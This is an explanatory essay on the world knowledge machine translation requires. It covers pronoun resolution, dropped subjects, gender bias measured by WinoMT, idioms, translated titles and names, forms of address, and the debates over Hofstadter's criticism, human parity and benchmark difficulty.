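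Language models are now good at the simpler cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* tested 12 of them on English–French examples in which the pronoun's antecedent is in the preceding sentence. In one example, a speaker hasn't been to the river for a while and is glad to see "it" again. The model receives a French translation of the first sentence and chooses between two translations of the second. The correct pronoun is *la* if the first translation uses *rivière* and *le* if it uses *fleuve*.

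GPT-4o chose correctly in 97 percent of cases when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and in 90 percent with the simplest prompt. GPT-4 did worse when asked to reason, scoring 88 percent compared with 94 percent with the simplest prompt. NLLB-200, a neural translation system, reached 64 percent. The final test had only 100 examples, so small differences mean little, and newer models may do better. The river example also names only one plausible antecedent, so a high score shows that a model can keep track of gender across sentences, but not that it could work out what the pronoun refers to in the trophy example.

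A model given more text may not use it well. The survey *Beyond the Sentence* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing the real context with random text hardly changed the translation scores, and concludes that the models were not using the context properly. This evidence is rather weak because automatic scores often miss pronoun errors. Extra text can even make a model less accurate. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) cites an English test in which models had to reuse a pronoun the text had already given for a person. Adding one harmless sentence about somebody else sharply lowered their accuracy.

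### When the source leaves out the subject

Translation into English can create the opposite problem, because Japanese and Chinese speakers often leave out a subject that listeners can infer, while an English sentence normally needs one. The translator has to supply a person (such as "I" or "you"), a number and sometimes a sex. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) lists Arabic and Korean as other languages that drop pronouns.

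For example, the Japanese sentences "Tanaka-sensei ni atta. Totemo yorokonde ita" literally mean "Met Dr Tanaka. Was very pleased." A natural translation would be "I met Dr Tanaka. She was very pleased", but neither "I" nor "she" is in the Japanese. The speaker is probably the person who met Tanaka, since the text mentions nobody else. The second verb is in a form usually used for another person's feelings, so Tanaka is probably the one who was pleased. But "she" is a guess, because *sensei* is a title for both men and women and Tanaka is a surname. An earlier sentence could settle it by calling Tanaka somebody's mother. World knowledge could settle it if the name were famous, as a translator who saw "Chancellor Merkel" would know to write "she".

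Language models also make mistakes of this kind. *Efficiently Exploring Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation with In-context Learning* (2024) gives an example of a Chinese sentence with no subject, about research on media and big data. Qwen-14B-Chat began its translation with "Our research", although the text was about one man's work. It correctly wrote "His" when a program had selected relevant context for the prompt. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) reports that systems translating from Japanese often choose a pronoun of the wrong gender or confuse who did what to whom, which can reverse the meaning of a story.

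### When a stereotype replaces reading

Many languages also mark sex in the nouns for people. In Spanish, a doctor is *el doctor* or *la doctora*, so a translator of "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" has to work out who "her" refers to. Grammar is enough to show that the doctor is a woman, because "her" would be "herself" if it referred to the nurse. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) shows a Spanish translation with a male doctor and a female nurse, which fits the stereotype but contradicts the source.

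They collected 3,888 English sentences of this type in a test set called WinoMT. It has almost equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. They tested four commercial systems on up to eight target languages each, and two academic systems on one language each. A program then found the word for the person in each translation and identified its gender, mostly from the form of the noun or its article. Human judges agreed with the program in 87 percent of the cases they checked. The last column below shows how much better Google Translate did on stereotypical roles than on non-stereotypical ones, in F1 points.

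| Target language | Correct gender | Advantage for stereotypical roles |
|---|---|---|
| French | 63.6% | 26.7 |
| German | 59.4% | 12.5 |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 37.8 |
| Spanish | 53.1% | 21.3 |
| Russian | 37.7% | 11.4 |

All the commercial systems had this advantage in every language they covered. Some errors were unavoidable, since French *soldat* ("soldier"), for example, has no feminine form in the test, but that can't explain the whole pattern. Stanovsky and colleagues also added "pretty" before the women and "handsome" before the men, which raised Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1 to 63.5 percent. The adjectives gave no new information about anyone's sex to a reader who had understood the sentence, but they improved the translations because one stereotype offset another.

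A wrong guess about a noun's gender can also make the rest of the sentence misleading. For "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", Google Translate wrote *el panadero*, a male baker, followed by *ella* ("she"). A reader would think *ella* refers to some other woman. Grammar alone doesn't show that "she" is the baker in the English sentence. A translator also has to know that messing up a kitchen is a reason to be disliked, and that a baker is likely to be in one.

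Translation systems sometimes get the gender wrong even when the source states it directly. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) applies the same approach to 288 German sentences. German nouns usually mark sex, as in *Arzt* for a male doctor and *Ärztin* for a female one, so the translator doesn't need to infer it. The paper still finds gender bias in most of the systems it tests.

### Sentences that give no basis for a choice

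"The doctor arrived late" doesn't indicate the doctor's sex, and neither knowledge nor reasoning can determine it from the sentence alone. *ConGA* (2026) finds that two systems based on language models mostly choose masculine forms in such cases. Individual choices are not always wrong, since many languages conventionally use the masculine for a person of unknown sex. But readers may picture a man, and a system that chooses the masculine millions of times will give them a false idea of who doctors are.

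Tests should separate sentences that a careful reader can resolve from those that give no reason to prefer either person. *Translate With Care* (2025) uses both types, in sentences about a man and a woman. In one example of the first type, Mary is a doctor, James is a teacher, and one of them probably enjoys helping sick people. The intended answer is Mary. In the second type, any choice would rest on a stereotype. The boundary is not very sharp, though, because teachers can enjoy helping sick people too, so "Mary" is only a likely answer.

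When the source leaves the choice open, the simplest response is to guess, but then the reader cannot tell which details the system made up. Sometimes the translator can avoid the choice. Davis noticed that Google Translate left out "they" when it translated the sentence about the dancing girls into Spanish, where a verb doesn't need a subject pronoun. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) tests whether language models can use neutral wording when the source does not specify a person's gender. Its instructions suggest neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing. In German, for example, a translator can call a male or female teacher a *Lehrkraft*, which sounds natural in a job advertisement but rather stiff in a novel.

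A system can also offer alternative translations. Stanovsky and colleagues mention that Google Translate had begun to let users choose between gendered translations in some cases. This works well for a single sentence, but a story with ten people of unknown sex would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, so the system would have to offer a separate choice for each person.

The last option is to ask the user, as Winograd's program did in 1971 when context and its knowledge of the blocks were not enough to interpret a sentence. People translating their own email can say whether their doctor is a woman, but readers of a foreign novel usually can't answer such questions. The system also has to recognise when a question is necessary. Asking which object is too big for the suitcase would only annoy the user, but a system that assumes Dr Tanaka is a man won't ask about the doctor's gender when it needs to.

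## What do idioms, names and cultural references require a translator to know?

A translator who has never seen the sentence about the trophy can work out the pronoun from general knowledge about containers. But a translator can't deduce that the French edition of *The Catcher in the Rye* is called *L'Attrape-cœurs* (roughly "the heart-catcher"), and has to know it already or look it up. The same is often true of idioms and customs, because they depend on conventions that could easily have been different.

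Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, wrote that a good translator of novels needs a command of both languages, preferably gained by living among speakers of the source language, and knowledge of the author's life and cultural background and of the society in which the story takes place. The translator also needs imagination, some creative ability and "everything that is included under experience". Bar-Hillel granted that a machine's translation of a novel would be worthless, and thought it would probably take millennia to build a machine as complex as a human being. He was more hopeful about scientific papers, because scientists learn to write for readers who know nothing about them or their culture. Specialised dictionaries would also help, since German *Rinde* can mean bark, rind or crust but always means the cortex in a paper on brain surgery.

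### Idioms that can also be literal

"My uncle kicked the bucket" means he died. The literal French translation, "Mon oncle a donné un coup de pied dans le seau", means he kicked a real bucket. A good translation is "Mon oncle a cassé sa pipe", literally "My uncle broke his pipe", which also means he died and is about as flippant as the English. "Mon oncle est mort" would keep the meaning but lose the tone.

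The translator also has to notice when a phrase that can be an idiom is meant literally. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) gives the example "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over", where the literal translation is correct. The paper also cites a list of strategies for translating idioms. Human translators can use a target-language idiom with the same meaning, in similar words or in different ones, copy the original idiom, paraphrase it or leave it out. Paraphrase is the most common choice when the target language has no matching idiom.

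Neural translation systems tend to translate idioms word by word because their training data mostly uses the same words literally. "Bucket" appears far more often in sentences about real buckets than in "kick the bucket", so the right French translation is nearly always *seau*. To translate the idiom correctly, the network must have memorised the meaning of the whole phrase and detect from the context that this meaning applies. Otherwise, the usual translations of the separate words remain the most probable output.

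Dankers and colleagues measured how often Transformer systems translate idioms word for word. They used the systems to translate about 37,000 English sentences into seven European languages. The sentences contained 1,482 different idioms, used either figuratively or literally. A program checked whether each translation contained the literal equivalent of a keyword in the idiom, such as *seau* for "bucket". By this measure, the systems translated 76 to 82 percent of the figurative idioms word for word, depending on the language. The figure was 91 to 95 percent for the literal uses, where a word-for-word translation is normally correct.

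These figures only approximate error rates. Some word-for-word translations are correct, such as the French *briser la glace* for "break the ice." The program also counted any translation without the literal keyword as a paraphrase, even if it was wrong. For figurative idioms, human annotators agreed with the program's labels in 74 to 97 percent of the cases they checked, depending on the language and the label.

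Dankers and colleagues also examined attention weights, which determine how much a Transformer's representation of each word draws on the other words. When a system paraphrased a figurative idiom, the idiom's words drew more on each other and less on the rest of the sentence than the words of a literal phrase did. This suggests that the encoder treated the idiom as a unit. The decoder also drew less on the idiom's noun while producing the paraphrase. By intervening in the network as it processed an idiom, they could change a paraphrase into a word-for-word translation. This is better evidence of a cause than the attention weights alone.

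Language models can also interpret an expression correctly but fail to use that interpretation when they translate. *Aligning Translation-Specific Understanding to General Understanding in Large Language Models* (2024) examined this in translations between Chinese and English. The ordinary translations were strongly biased towards literal wording. Having the model first pick out and interpret difficult words resolved 71 to 88 percent of the cases in which it had mistranslated an expression it could interpret correctly. Most of the remaining failures involved words that the model had not picked out as difficult. The exact numbers partly reflect the taste of the one senior translator who judged each direction, and the models are now old. Still, the result fits GPT-4's performance on CRoW, where adding the relevant fact to the prompt helped surprisingly little.

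### Titles that nobody can translate

The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*. A program that translates "Qual è la trama de *Il giovane Holden*?" word for word produces "What is the plot of *The Young Holden*?" The English is fluent, and a reader would probably assume that a book with this title exists. The Spanish title, *El guardián entre el centeno*, is much closer to the original, so a translator can't rely on a general rule for translating titles.

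*Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents XC-Translate, a test built from such names. It has about 5,000 short English questions for each of ten target languages, including French, Arabic and Thai. The names come from Wikidata, a public database that lists people, books, places and other entities with their names in many languages. Conia and colleagues selected entities whose English names differed substantially from their names in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and from literal translations of those names. Human translators then wrote reference translations and listed which names were acceptable. A system gets credit if its output contains one of the acceptable names.

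The table gives averages over the ten languages. COMET is a neural measure of overall translation quality.

| System | BLEU | COMET | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 39.5 | 81.9 | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 | 50.9 | 82.1 | 25.3% |
| NLLB-200 with names from Wikidata | 51.8 | 84.6 | 41.1% |

GPT-4 translated 36.4 percent of the names correctly in Turkish, its best language, and 5.4 percent in Thai, its worst. These scores are weak evidence of how well it translates names in ordinary text, because the test was built from names that change between languages.

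The system in the last row looks names up instead of relying on what it learned in training. One network turns the source text and each entity's name and description into lists of numbers, then selects up to three entities whose numbers are most similar to the text's. The system adds the names of these entities in both languages, such as "The Catcher in the Rye → L'Attrape-cœurs", to the source text and passes the result to the translation network along with the entities' numbers. The right entity came first in 85.9 percent of cases and was among the first three in 92.1 percent, so the search was not the main difficulty. Even when Conia and colleagues supplied the correct entities by hand, the score for names rose by only 11.6 percent.

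A year later, Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, reported on a competition that used the same test. Twenty-five teams entered 53 systems, most of them built on language models. Some systems received the Wikidata number of the entity in each sentence, which a program can use to fetch its name in the target language. The others had to identify the entity themselves. Selected results show how much this help mattered:

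| System | Received the entity | COMET | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, trained further for the task | Yes | 94.7 | 89.1% |
| SALT, which looked up names in Wikidata | No | 91.8 | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o with retrieved information | No | 91.7 | 45.3% |
| Gemini without examples | No | 89.3 | 33.6% |

SALT and the GPT-4o system have almost the same COMET score, although SALT got far more names right. A wrong title barely lowers COMET, much as a single wrong word barely lowers BLEU. The organisers therefore ranked the systems by the harmonic mean of the COMET score (C) and the percentage of correct names (M), 2CM/(C + M). SALT scored 83.6 and the GPT-4o system 60.5.

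Xu reports in *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation* that looking names up raised accuracy on them by up to 63 percentage points. But even the best systems given the entity got about one name in ten wrong. According to Conia and colleagues, some ignored the name they were given and translated the original literally, presumably because the two names looked unrelated. Others did not fit the name to the sentence's grammar. In German, for example, *Der Fänger im Roggen* can become "des *Fängers im Roggen*" after a word like "plot". *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a system that tries to catch such mistakes by having the language model check and revise its own translation, including the name. The system got 88.5 percent of the names right, slightly below the best result.

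### Forms of address

Suppose a woman in a French film asks a new colleague, "On peut se tutoyer ?" She is proposing that they switch from *vous*, the polite word for "you", to *tu*, which people use with friends and family. The literal subtitle "Can we call each other 'tu'?" would confuse viewers who don't know French. If her name is Claire, a good subtitle would be "Call me Claire", since English speakers can mark the same step by using first names. The translator has to know what the switch means, what her name is, and whether the colleague has already called her Claire in the English subtitles.

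Translating from English can be harder because "you" doesn't show how formal a relationship is. In German, "Can you help me?" is "Kannst du mir helfen?" to a friend and "Können Sie mir helfen?" to a stranger. The translator of a novel has to choose for every pair of characters and, if two of them become close, decide in which scene they switch to *du*. The English text may contain hints, such as "Mr Brown" changing to "Tom". The right choice also depends on the period. A married couple in a nineteenth-century French drawing room might well call each other *vous*, which would sound very odd between a couple in a modern flat. Bar-Hillel's list includes this kind of social knowledge. A system that translates each sentence separately can also switch between *du* and *Sie* within one conversation, even if each sentence is correct by itself.

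### References that foreign readers don't recognise

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has translated Pushkin, discusses a difficult cultural reference from a memoir by the Chinese playwright Yang Jiang in his *Atlantic* essay *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). Yang's husband has just joined the committee that translates the works of Mao, and an old friend comes from the city to congratulate him. After the friend leaves, the husband says uneasily that the man expected him to become a *nanshufang xingzou*. Character by character, this means "south book room go walk". Google Translate produced "South study walking".

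Hofstadter didn't know the phrase either, so he searched online and learned that in the Qing dynasty it referred to a scholar who helped the emperor write official statements in the south study of the palace. The last two characters, which look like "go walk", mean an aide. He translated the phrase as "South Study special aide".

That is accurate, but many English readers still won't see why the husband said it. The friend apparently imagined that translating Mao would be like serving at the emperor's side. A translator can handle this in several ways:

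| Approach | Possible translation | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reference | He thought I was going to become a South Study special aide. | Readers who know Chinese history |
| Explain it | He thought I was going to become a South Study aide, like the scholars who wrote for the emperor. | General readers of the memoir |
| Replace it | He thought I was going to have the emperor's ear. | Viewers of a film, who have two seconds to read |

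All three translations can be right, depending on who will read the text and why. Hofstadter made a similar choice with the German *Habilitation*, a qualification for teaching at a university. The English word "habilitation" exists, but few English readers know it, so he wrote about young scholars "who had not yet earned the right to teach university classes". In a letter between two European universities, "habilitation" would be shorter and more exact. Hofstadter pointed out that Google Translate never adds such explanations because it has no model of what its readers know. A prompt can at least give a language model this information, for example by asking for a translation of the memoir for teenagers.

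### Hofstadter's broader criticism

Hofstadter's main claim was that Google Translate processed words without understanding anything. One of his tests was a short text about a couple, which begins "In their house, everything comes in pairs" and lists a car, towels and a library for him and the same for her. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so *sa voiture* can mean "his car" or "her car". Google Translate produced "Il y a sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. Hofstadter's own version, "sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui", adds words meaning "hers" and "his". When he gave this French text to the program, it returned "his own car and his own car". He thought human readers would see the point at once because they know about couples, houses and matching towels.

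He also argued that much more data would not solve the problem, since a program without ideas would only learn more about which words go together. He thought machines could in principle understand, and he expected them to translate well once they had ideas and experiences as people do, but he believed this was extremely far away.

In Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, objected that Hofstadter was criticising the program for not translating as well as he himself did. The comparison was rather uneven, since Hofstadter spent hours on one paragraph about the South Study and could search the web, while the program took seconds and could not look anything up. However, the loss of "his" and "her" was a plain mistake that an ordinary bilingual person would have avoided without research.

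Translating a translation back into the original language is a common way to check it, but this can miss the mistakes Hofstadter had in mind. *Making AI meaningful again* (2019) reprints his first sentence with Google's French version, "Dans leur maison, tout vient en paires". Google's translation back into English was almost identical to the original. The French copies the English expression "comes in pairs", so translating each word back restores the English, however unnatural the French is. Hofstadter's own French version says that they have everything *en double*.

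Hofstadter later acknowledged that the programs had improved. Mind Matters' *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (2022) describes an experiment in which he gave Google Translate and DeepL meaningless text. Language Log's *Is there no / any longer a reason / need to learn a foreign language?* discusses his 2023 essay, which counted both programs and ChatGPT among today's powerful technologies. By then his main concern was that people who rely on them lose something by not learning languages.

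None of these works repeats his 2018 tests on a current language model, and his examples, like the one about John's toy box, are now probably in such models' training data. Since 2016, Davis has kept a list of other easy sentences that translation programs get wrong. The list is on NYU's page *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, which reports that the best public systems have steadily improved but still fail on many of the sentences.

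*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) includes an example similar to the his-and-hers test, which asks for a Czech translation of "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, refers to a woman, but only men can hold the men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. The two language models would very likely have said that the nurses were men if asked. A failure to apply knowledge therefore explains this mistake better than Hofstadter's view that the program has no knowledge of the situation.

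### Why there is no single correct translation

Even experts can disagree about what a text means. In *The Tale of Genji*, an eleventh-century Japanese novel, Genji has a nightmare about a dead lover and wakes beside his beloved Murasaki. She wonders what is wrong, and one of them lies motionless, but the Japanese leaves out the subject, so translators have to decide which. According to SWET's *ChatGTP Chatter*, three of the four published English translations say Murasaki lies still, while the German, French, Dutch and Italian ones say Genji does. The novelist Tanizaki, who translated the book into modern Japanese, suggests that Genji pretends to be asleep to avoid explaining his dream, which changes the scene considerably.

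Simple sentences also have several good translations. *Enhancing Entity Aware Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning* (2025) shows two accepted Italian translations, from the competition's training data, of a question about the children's song "Girotondo". One begins with *Puoi* and the other with *Sai*, both meaning "can you". One treats the name as a title, and the other as an ordinary noun with an article. A system that produced either version should get full marks.

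An automatic measure can easily score the wrong one of several fluent translations highest. In an example from Zouhar and colleagues, someone apparently speaking of a racehorse says that "he" was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used a Czech verb for going on a journey. Human judges gave this translation the lowest rating, 70 percent, but it got the highest automatic score, 86.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that he ran wonderfully, which got 100 percent from the judges and an automatic score of 83.2 percent. The human translator chose "galloped", which got 90 and 84.4 percent respectively. It is unclear why the judges gave the human translation less than 100 percent.

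Their benchmark replaces such scores with rules for individual sentences. It contains 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages. The contributor of an example writes a correct translation, looks at what several systems produce, and describes the mistakes to check for. For the nurses, the rule is that the translation must not use *sestra* or a similar feminine word. A language model then checks each translation against the rules, and the translation passes only if it satisfies all of them. The model can check for a mistake it would have made itself, because the rule describes it. The contributor's own translation must also pass, to show that the rules can all be satisfied.

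However, these rules don't define a good translation. A translation that avoids *sestra* but turns the 100 metres into a marathon would pass the rule about the nurses, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not cover every aspect of quality. A complete formal specification would have to list every acceptable translation of every possible text, for every purpose and kind of reader. Nobody has written one, and Drexler argues that a task does not need one. In practice, people define the task through the translations they write, the names they accept, the errors they mark and the versions they prefer. These examples reflect the purposes they were made for. A system that learned mainly from film subtitles would probably tend to shorten or drop references that the editor of a scholarly edition would explain in a footnote.

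## How often does translation need this knowledge?

Researchers chose most of the sentences about pens, trophies and nurses because they are hard. Everyday text contains many sentences like "Delivery takes three to five days", which a system can translate correctly without any knowledge of parcels. There seems to be no reliable count of how many sentences need an unstated fact, and the number would depend on the type of text and the target language. Some indirect evidence comes from how well systems with little knowledge translate, and from the texts on which good systems still fail.

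### Useful translation with few facts

A group at the University of Montreal built Météo, the weather system that Hutchins mentions, to translate Canadian forecasts from English into French. It went into daily use in 1977. Its dictionary had roughly 1,500 entries, many of them place names, and the forecasts used a telegraphic style with very few verbs. In a forecast, "High 15" means a maximum temperature of 15 degrees, so the French is "Maximum 15". Elsewhere "high" can describe a building, a price or someone who has taken drugs, but the designers could ignore those senses. Météo translated over 90 percent of the sentences and passed those it couldn't analyse to a human translator. This made many of its failures easy to notice, whereas a neural system usually produces a fluent sentence whether or not it is right.

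The Firefox browser translates web pages on the user's own computer, with models that grew out of a European research project called Bergamot. The smallest have about 17 million parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) and take up about 17 megabytes each, which leaves little room for facts about tributaries or book titles. Their developers train them to imitate the translations of a larger model. In comparisons by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the browser's models typically score a few percent below Google Translate on COMET. That is good enough to follow a foreign news story or find a museum's opening hours. The small gap doesn't show that the browser's models contain nearly as much knowledge as Google's, because a wrong name or title barely lowers a COMET score.

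Developers even have trouble finding texts hard enough for large models to learn from. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cohere trained a translation model with 218 billion parameters. After the first stage of training, the model translated more than 90 percent of its training documents without a major error. The developers then used an automatic judge to find the documents that still caused problems. Such a judge can miss errors, so the true share may be lower, but most of the documents were evidently not very difficult.

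### How averages hide rare errors

A system can be right about almost every sentence and still make mistakes in most long documents. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 2 percent of sentences need an unstated fact, and that the system guesses right in half of those cases. If it makes no other mistakes, 99 percent of its sentences are correct. The probability that a document of 100 sentences contains no such error is then

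0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so 63 percent of these documents contain at least one. The next table also shows a better system that guesses right nine times out of ten.

| Right guesses | Correct sentences | Error-free, 10 sentences | Error-free, 100 sentences | Error-free, 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 37% | almost none |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

These two systems would have nearly the same average score. If each error lowered a sentence's score by 25 points out of 100, the first system would lose 0.25 points on average and the second 0.05.

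The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is not quite realistic. A story about a playpen may contain the word "pen" forty times, and a system that gets it wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Errors are therefore concentrated in fewer documents, and more than 37 percent of documents have none. The harm an error does also varies a lot. A wrong pronoun in a hotel review is harmless, but one in a medical leaflet could lead a parent to give a drug to the wrong child. If a system could identify the sentences it was guessing at, as Météo identified those it couldn't analyse, a translator would have to check only two sentences in every hundred.

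### The dispute over human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed to have matched human translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to machine and human translations. They used about 2,000 sentences from the 2017 test of WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Bilingual raters saw one sentence at a time and scored how well the translation conveyed the source, from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and the professional translations the company had ordered both averaged about 69.

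Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They used only articles originally written in Chinese and had professional translators compare Microsoft's translation with the human one, either sentence by sentence or as whole documents. Some judged how well the translation conveyed the source (adequacy), and others judged fluency without seeing the Chinese.

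| What the raters compared | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy of whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The difference in adequacy between machine and human translations of single sentences was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When raters saw whole documents, they clearly preferred the human translations. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice that the translation gives a company two different names in the same article, or that "he" in the third sentence should be "she".

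Toral, Castilho and colleagues also found, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than text originally written in Chinese, and it is easier to translate back into English. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's. Professional translators agreed with each other more often than other bilingual raters did, and they distinguished more clearly between human and machine translations. Some of the human translations in the test also had flaws, which made parity easier to reach.

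Microsoft's result was therefore correct for the test it used, but the test was too lenient to support a general claim about translators. The dispute provides less evidence about how often translation needs world knowledge, because the raters didn't explain why they preferred one translation to another. Microsoft's system also translated each sentence separately, so many of the faults that show up only in whole documents probably came from missing context rather than missing facts about the world.

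### When the test texts became too easy

By 2024, the best systems did so well on the WMT texts that the scores revealed little about their weaknesses. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti et al., 2025) examined the results. Human raters had marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. The best system for each language almost always scored 90 or higher, and nearly every text had at least one translation in that range. In Spanish, the top systems made hardly any errors.

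Kocmi and colleagues later compared the WMT texts from 2024 and 2026. Human raters marked the errors that the same system made on both sets in nine widely used languages. The system made at least one major error in 15.8 percent of the 2024 passages and 24.0 percent of the 2026 ones. The rate rose from 22.9 to 37.1 percent in German and from 14.2 to 34.9 percent in Mexican Spanish. It hardly changed in Italian and fell from 29.9 to 19.3 percent in Korean.

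The drop in Korean suggests that more than the texts changed. The two evaluations took place in different months, with slightly different raters and different competing systems, so Kocmi and colleagues advise some caution. The overall increase still makes it likely that the 2026 texts are harder, but exactly how much harder is uncertain.

Kocmi and colleagues call the 2024 texts "nearly solved". That seems too generous for this system, which made a major error in about one passage in six. If errors were independent, only 18 percent of documents with ten such passages would have no major errors, or 6 percent at the 2026 error rate. Proietti and colleagues may be more optimistic partly because they looked at the best system for each language.

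### What makes the remaining texts hard

Neither comparison shows how many of these errors come from missing world knowledge. The raters recorded how serious an error was, but not its cause. A long sentence, an unfamiliar style or a language with little training data can also lead to mistakes. A lack of training data can't explain the errors in the WMT comparison, since all nine languages have plenty. There is some indirect evidence for the other causes.

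Proietti and colleagues tested whether simple properties of a text predict how well systems will translate it. They used a rank correlation, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect ranking. Length reached 0.12 and grammatical complexity 0.08, while word rarity was no help, at −0.04. A neural network trained on ratings of earlier translations did best, at 0.18. Even the best possible predictor would reach only 0.22 if it had to give each text a single difficulty score for all languages and systems. The remaining variation depends on the particular language and system, or on chance differences between ratings.

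The texts that the network picked as hardest are more informative than the correlations. One is "City get a nice easy draw at home." A translator has to know that City is a football club and that the draw decides which team it will play. A German translator who thinks of a tied match would write *Unentschieden* instead of *Los*. Another hard text is about a woman who refuses to use a supermarket's express lane because the sign says "12 items or less" instead of "fewer". The difficulty there is mostly linguistic, because many languages have a single word for "less" and "fewer". "Washington" was among the easiest texts, although it could be a city, a state or a president, because many languages use the same name for all three and the translator doesn't have to choose.

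In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) searched the web for topics that are hard to translate. A language model generated a list of about 3,000 topics and used Google to find English texts on them. Google Translate and two language models translated the texts into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian, and another model rated the results. A text's difficulty is 100 minus its average rating. Because testing every topic thoroughly would be expensive, the program switched at random between trying new topics and taking more texts from those with the worst translations so far. The table compares two of the topics it found with parts of existing test sets, including FLORES, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia.

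| Texts | Average length in words | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES, travel | 21 | 4.6 |
| WMT 2025, dialogue | 179 | 5.7 |
| WMT 2024, social media | 16 | 10.1 |
| WMT 2025, speech | 145 | 17.3 |
| Web, leasehold estates | 32 | 29.6 |
| Web, prison and jail | 29 | 39.5 |

Length clearly isn't the main reason some texts are harder to translate. The dialogues are the longest texts in the table and among the easiest, while the texts about prisons and jails are short and by far the hardest. The five hardest topics that Xu and colleagues list are all about law. The difficulty ratings came from a Gemini model, which might have misjudged some kinds of text, but the translations also scored worse on an independent neural measure as the search went on.

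Even these texts test more than world knowledge. In American English, a jail usually holds people who are awaiting trial or serving short sentences, and a prison holds those with longer ones. German *Gefängnis* covers both. A translator needs to know the legal difference, but also has to find two German expressions for a distinction that German doesn't normally make.

*HardMTBench* compares subjects more directly. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Tencent selected 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts from twelve subjects, mainly using a language model's ratings of how much specialist knowledge each text contained and how hard it was to translate. Another model scored the translations of 22 systems. The next table shows Chinese–English scores for two of them and the average for all 22.

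| System | FLORES | HardMTBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.4 | 77.8 |
| Average of 22 systems | 92.7 | 86.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored 3.5 points lower on HardMTBench than on FLORES, and Microsoft Translator scored 11.6 points lower, so the gap between them more than doubled. This would be expected if broad knowledge helps in translating specialised texts. But the HardMTBench texts are also longer, and Li and colleagues selected them partly for general difficulty, so the comparison can't separate the effects of knowledge, length and difficulty.

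The results for individual fields make knowledge look less important. Finance and law have high ratings for specialist knowledge, at about 75 out of 100, but systems did best on them, with average scores of 92. Sports texts have a knowledge rating of only 52 and scored lower, at 87. Across the twelve fields, the correlation between knowledge rating and translation score is practically zero, at about 0.03. Twelve averages are not much data, but a plausible explanation is that financial reports use many technical terms with standard translations, which a system can learn like any other vocabulary. It can translate "amortisation" in the usual way without knowing who owns the company. History scored lowest by far, at 76, although its knowledge rating was about the same as that of law. Old titles, unusual names and archaic wording may explain this as well as missing facts do.

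Researchers have also used language models to write harder texts. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 100 English texts from WMT 2024. A language model used each text and its translation to rewrite the text so that it was harder to translate. It repeated this ten times, and the program kept the version with the worst translation. One automatic judge's score for translation quality fell from 90 to 68. The rewriting also made the words rarer and the sentences more complex, and lowered the naturalness rating from 93 to 83. When the language model wrote texts from scratch, translation quality fell further, to 45, but so did naturalness, to 30.

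The examples show several kinds of difficulty. In one, somebody learning to fly is going to practise stalls and slow flight, and the rewritten version adds "some unusual attitudes". An attitude is the aircraft's position in the air, but a translator who knows nothing about flying might think the word refers to the pilot's opinions. In another, "Another one has been found!" becomes "Another rabbit hole of lies was found!", which adds an idiom. A third imitates the way excited people mistype a row of exclamation marks. Only the first obviously depends on a fact about the world.

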